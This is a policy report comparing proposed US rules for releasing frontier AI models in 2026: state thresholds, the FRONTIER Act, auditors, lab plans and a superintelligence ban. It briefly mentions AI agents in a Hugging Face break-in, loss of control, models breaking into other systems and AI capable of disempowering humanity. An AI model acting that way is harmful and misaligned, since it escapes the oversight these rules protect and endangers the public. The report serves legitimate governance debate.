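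Uncertainty about release rules has not stopped investment in frontier AI, but investment might have been somewhat higher with clear rules. If the effect were as large as the one Julio and Yook found, Anthropic would have raised about $85.4 billion instead of $81.3 billion. Nobody could detect a $4 billion shortfall in a year when the company's value sometimes changed by more than $100 billion in a day.

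The totals also provide almost no information about small labs, because three or four companies account for most of the money. Those are the companies that can afford lawyers, staff with security clearances and a delayed launch. If a startup gave up on a model for finding software flaws because its backers didn't understand the rules, these figures wouldn't show it.

Economists could look for this effect by comparing startups whose models might cross the government's cyber threshold with startups that make, say, music or image generators. If funding slowed after June for the first group but kept growing for the second, unclear rules would be a likely reason. However, the first group also faces direct competition from the big labs' increasingly capable hacking models, and investors may have left for that reason alone.

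## Proposals for rules that are fixed in advance

In 2026, members of Congress, the leading labs and outside experts proposed replacing case-by-case decisions about new models with rules that labs could read in advance. None of the proposals had become law by early December. They differ most on whether the government should be able to stop a release and who should test the models.

### Rules or discretion

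The best case for fixed rules is an old argument from economics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott pointed out that a government with discretion is tempted to break a sensible promise once people have relied on it. Patents were one of their examples. A government wants inventors to expect protection, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it. Frontier models raise a similar problem. Officials want American labs to spend billions on training, so they promise to regulate lightly. Once a model is finished, the lab has already spent the money, and officials lose very little by holding the model back. A lab that foresees this won't trust the promise much unless a law makes it hard to break.

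Published rules would also let a lab prove favoritism, which is very hard while the threshold is secret.

But fixed rules go out of date quickly in this field. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of hacking skill every year. A lab that needs 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations today could build an equally dangerous model next year with 0.8 × 10²⁶, and the law would not cover it. Labs can also avoid a threshold by stopping just below it, or by training a small model on a large one's answers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thinks rules aimed at single models will always have this problem, according to Huxiu's *GPT-5.6与Mythos5，第一代白宫“许可”的模型* (2026).

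Discretion is most useful against dangers that nobody foresaw. A legislator writing rules in 2024 would probably not have planned for the Hugging Face break-in, which involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If a larger break-in like it happened, few people would want officials to wait for a public comment period. Officials may also have secret intelligence about who is using a model. The June order against Anthropic shows the drawback of discretion, since the company had to guess what would satisfy the government.

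The choice also depends on how often a situation comes up. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that detailed rules cost more to write than vague standards but less to apply, so rules are the better choice when similar cases recur. Model launches now come every few weeks, while emergencies are rare and usually differ from one another. That favors fixed rules for ordinary launches and a limited power to improvise in emergencies.

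### The backlog argument

The most practical objection to reviewing every release is that the reviewers would fall behind. Suppose they can finish 24 models a year and labs submit 36. After one year, 12 models are waiting, and a lab that submits a model then waits six months for its review to start. After two years the wait is a year, by which time the model is obsolete.

These numbers are invented but not extreme. CAISI had done about 40 evaluations by May, or roughly two a month since its first agreements. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. Launches also cluster, as in September, when Anthropic and OpenAI released flagship models two days apart. A team that could handle the yearly total might still have a backlog that week.

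This is a strong argument against reviewing every update but a much weaker one against reviewing only a few flagship models. It also assumes that a late review delays the launch, but legislators could allow a launch to go ahead if its review is late. Several of the proposals avoid the queue by inspecting companies on a regular schedule instead of reviewing each launch.

### Thresholds in California and New York

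Two states already publish the kind of coverage rule that the federal framework lacks, with thresholds that a lab can check itself against months before it finishes training. California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

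The California law took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic explained beforehand that the law would make compulsory what some labs already did, such as publishing safety tests with each new model. Both states also require labs to report serious incidents, but neither requires state approval before a launch.

A California lab that crosses the threshold has to publish documents and keep its promises, which a big company can do without delaying a launch. If crossing it also meant waiting two months to launch, labs would have a much stronger reason to train just below it. The states have shown that a legislature can publish a workable threshold, but not that it would still work if labs had that much reason to avoid it.

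A rule's thresholds also determine which labs it covers. California's law wouldn't cover a startup that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, spent $2 billion a year on research and had almost no sales. Anthropic's proposal would, because it sets the line at 10²⁵ operations and counts research spending as well as revenue.

OpenAI wants Congress to turn the states' approach into a national standard. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) calls this "reverse federalism", in which the states first settle on similar laws and Congress then adopts them.

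### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to separating ordinary launches from emergencies. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with two more members from each party. It grew out of a broader draft they released in June, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

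The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also starts at 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as companies grow:

- Any developer above that line must publish a report on each new or substantially changed model, no later than the day it launches.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, pay for an annual audit and register with the Commerce Department.
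- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a private auditor licensed by the department, which the bill calls an independent verification organization.

Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to define a "substantial" change, which would give labs a rule for point updates. The bill would let Commerce raise the thresholds with at least 180 days' notice, but not lower them. This protects small labs from unexpectedly becoming covered, but if dangerous models become cheaper to train, officials would have to go back to Congress to cover them.

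The test is much less precise than the coverage rule. A developer must reduce risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk", which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether a developer has met this test. But an unfavorable report would not by itself delay a release. The auditor reports on the company at least every six months, and the company then has 14 days to tell the auditor how it will fix any problems.

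To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to issue an emergency order on the ground of "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill sets out the steps:

- The Secretary first gives the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If there is no time for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing.
- A provisional order takes effect at once and lapses after 45 days at most.
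- The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show adequate evidence for the order.
- A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with new findings based on the facts at that time.
- The developer can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days of the lawsuit.

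Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the order before it became final. The government could therefore repeat June's 18-day shutdown without a judge reviewing it. Anthropic would still have been better off under this bill, because even a provisional order must describe the danger, state what would end the restriction and identify any available fix. In June the company had to work those out in negotiations.

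One weakness in the bill's drafting is that it gives officials a reason to withhold the methods labs want to read. The department must apply any methods the Secretary has published for judging the danger before it makes its formal finding, so a Secretary who publishes none avoids that work.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent much of the disputed use of export law. But Lutnick's June letter cited foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could claim that this is a different ground. The bill might even cover an informal request like the one OpenAI received, since it applies to any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. However, its remedy would add little in that case, because it declares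 the action unenforceable and a request is already unenforceable.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports complaints from parts of the industry about an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* says many observers doubted the draft would get out of committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the later bill, H.R. 9925, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and no vote on it is known. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

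### Private auditors

The idea of licensed auditors draws heavily on Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposed that private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, certify labs that volunteer. In return, a certified lab would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

Since the June interventions, Ball has argued that the government should regulate labs and stop trying to regulate individual models. Under his plan, as summarized in SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, auditors would check each lab against its own published safety framework. The standard would be very predictable because the lab would have written it, but it would also be easy to pass if the lab made it undemanding.

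LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that a developer will choose a lenient auditor. It proposes requiring labs to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money. The FRONTIER Act does nearly the opposite by making auditors immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. It gives developers no such immunity.

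Commerce would still have to revoke an auditor's license if a model the auditor verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had warned the lab and the lab had ignored the warning. Supporters also expect the bill to create a profession. An article in Fortune (2026) compares the auditors to the inspectors and standards bodies that developed around other industries. Auditors would need unusual access to do the job well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for "deep, secure access to non-public information", and the bill would give licensed auditors access to unredacted records, staff and systems.

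Google would put a single industry body in charge of standards. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describes an independent organization, backed by industry and overseen by the federal government, that would verify voluntary audits. According to Tech Policy Press, industry would fund the organization and share its board seats with independent members, and the audits would take place before release. Industry funding would let the organization pay enough to hire good specialists.

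The model for this body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the SEC. But brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA, and it can expel them, so a body that checks only volunteers would have far less power. There is also a risk that the leading labs would write standards that suit themselves, although everyone could at least read them.

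This idea has had the most support inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version that the White House chief of staff was reviewing in July, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026). The SEC would oversee the new body, but its existing power to supervise such bodies concerns the securities business, so Congress would probably have to extend that power. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wanted such a body working by the end of the year, according to an essay in Lawfare, but there is no public sign that this will happen.

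### Whether an agency should be able to block a model

OpenAI and Anthropic both want compulsory testing, but they disagree about what should happen after a bad result.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed the executive order, proposes that the most capable models go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and equipment. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it, the lab could release the model without penalty. A company applying for an export license, by contrast, has to wait until BIS decides. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. The lab would have to publish the findings and its response. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

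This is the easiest plan to schedule a release around, because the lab would know the date by which it would be free to launch. But the lab would have little reason to help CAISI finish on time, and Congress could end the reviews by cutting their funding. OpenAI does propose one penalty with some force, a ban on federal agencies using frontier systems that have not had a recognized safety evaluation.

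In its June plan, Anthropic (2026) argues that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous models, and offers legislators several options. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release more models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other three.

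Anthropic's plan limits these powers. Under one option, the agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding that a model still poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. Under another, the agency would have to go to court for every remedy. The plan also calls for fast judicial review and for treating equally capable models alike. Anthropic had none of these protections when Commerce restricted Fable 5, so it has an interest in these limits, as does any other lab that might come into conflict with an administration.

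The two companies also disagree about when federal law should override state law. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law is at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's plan, and only on the specific subjects that law covers. The House sponsors are closer to OpenAI. DLA Piper (2026) warned that the sponsors' June draft could override all three state frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing new requirements that developers disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents.

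In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Martijn Rasser (2026) proposes a new security review agency created by statute, with emergency powers designed for AI, proper funding and safeguards against capture by the companies it regulates. Rasser replies to people who fear capture that it has already happened, because in June an unvalidated claim by one company took another's product off the market. A permanent agency might receive the same complaint from the same rival, but it would have a standard way to test the claim before acting.

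Rasser also wants American and allied governments to recognize each other's reviews eventually, which could spare a lab from repeating the same tests in London. How much the agency would help labs plan depends on what Congress put in the statute. If the law let the agency choose its own thresholds and deadlines, labs would still face uncertainty, now about what the agency would decide.

### The Sanders-Casar ban

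*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence. Their summary defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes AI able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity." The bill would pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and a process for reviewing models.

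A ban is predictable only if a lab knows what falls under it. Reason argued in November, in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that today's best models already match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Violations carry prison terms of up to 20 years, so few executives would want to test the definition. The pause also has no end date, since it lasts until the agency is ready.

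Axios reported that Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3 without releasing its full text. The bill has not become law. Reason reported that Casar had named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

The table compares the two bills with the OpenAI and Anthropic plans. For the ban, it follows the sponsors' summary.

| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic | OpenAI | Sanders-Casar ban |
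|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10²⁶ operations; more duties for larger companies | More than 10²⁵ operations, plus over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly research spending | The most capable models; no figure | AI at or above human level across many tasks; a pause for all "advanced" AI |
| Test | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | No significant risk of catastrophe after safeguards | CAISI evaluation without a pass mark | Rules the new agency would write |
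| Timing | No wait before launch | No fixed wait; reports at launch and every six months | A statutory deadline of unstated length; release allowed if CAISI is late | Pause until the agency has rules |
| Remedy | Fines; emergency orders lasting up to 45 days, then 90 | Options from fines to restricting released models | Penalties for breaking safety and reporting duties; no power to block | Destruction of banned systems, prison, a "corporate death penalty" |
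| Appeal | Hearing, then court review of final orders | Fast court review, as one option | No release decision to appeal | None mentioned |

### The September commitment

For now, the country has a promise, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which six companies signed at the White House in September. Its four points commit the companies to outside audits, board oversight, monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment, and giving the responsible staff enough power to keep models from breaking into other systems, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

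The White House announced no way to enforce any of this, and the accord sets no threshold, passing score or deadline for the government. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Duball noted that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which usually pursues companies for deceiving the public about their practices.

The accord might still prepare companies for a law, because a lab that already has outside auditors and a board committee would find much of the FRONTIER Act familiar. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start". But Trump still opposes federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that advances in the technology had made the ideas in an earlier House report obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". The companies also disagree. Gao describes Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as a separate camp that opposes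 early restrictions on models and defends open weights.

### What drug reviews suggest about deadlines

Congress addressed a similar backlog in drug reviews with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. New drugs had commonly waited more than two years for a decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The act let the FDA charge companies for reviews, and in return the agency accepted target times. It now aims to decide 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority ones within 6. For a drug with a new active ingredient, these periods begin after a 60-day initial check, so the full wait is about 12 months for a standard application and 8 for a priority one.

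The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The money may have done more than the deadlines to speed up reviews. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003) that the number of FDA staff mattered more than whether fees or taxes paid for them.

Deadlines may also lead reviewers to rush. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched up just before the deadline, and that drugs approved in the two months before it were more likely to run into safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and so few drugs are withdrawn that a handful of cases can change the result. But the pressure to hurry would be even stronger under OpenAI's plan. If the FDA misses a deadline,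 the drug still waits for approval, whereas CAISI would lose its chance to finish its review before the public got the model.

Fees would be the easiest part of drug review to copy. A drug company pays more than $4 million for an application with clinical data, roughly what Anthropic earned per hour in the first half of 2026. The FRONTIER Act charges developers only enough to cover the cost of registration. A fee that also paid for testers would do much more to prevent a backlog.

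Drug review times would be too long for frontier models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so even a six-month priority review of the first model would have been less than half finished when the second was ready. A drug company can recover part of the patent time it loses to testing and review, but a lab has no comparable way to make up for a lost lead.

An approved pill also stays the same, whereas a model may get new tools, safeguards and training after launch. Someone may also find a way around its filters without the lab changing anything. When companies do change an approved drug, the FDA has them report small changes once a year and get permission first for large ones. An AI rule could sort updates similarly, though a lab can't always tell beforehand which small update will make a model much better at hacking.

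The biggest difference between reviewing AI models and approving drugs is foreign competition. Nobody can keep published model weights out of the country the way the FDA can keep an unapproved foreign drug out of American pharmacies. Suppose a Chinese lab is four months behind and publishes everything it builds. If the US government holds an American model for ten months, attackers will have an equally capable model for the last six months, while American hospitals and banks are still waiting for the American one. A review that takes a few weeks and lets defenders use the model during that time avoids this problem.
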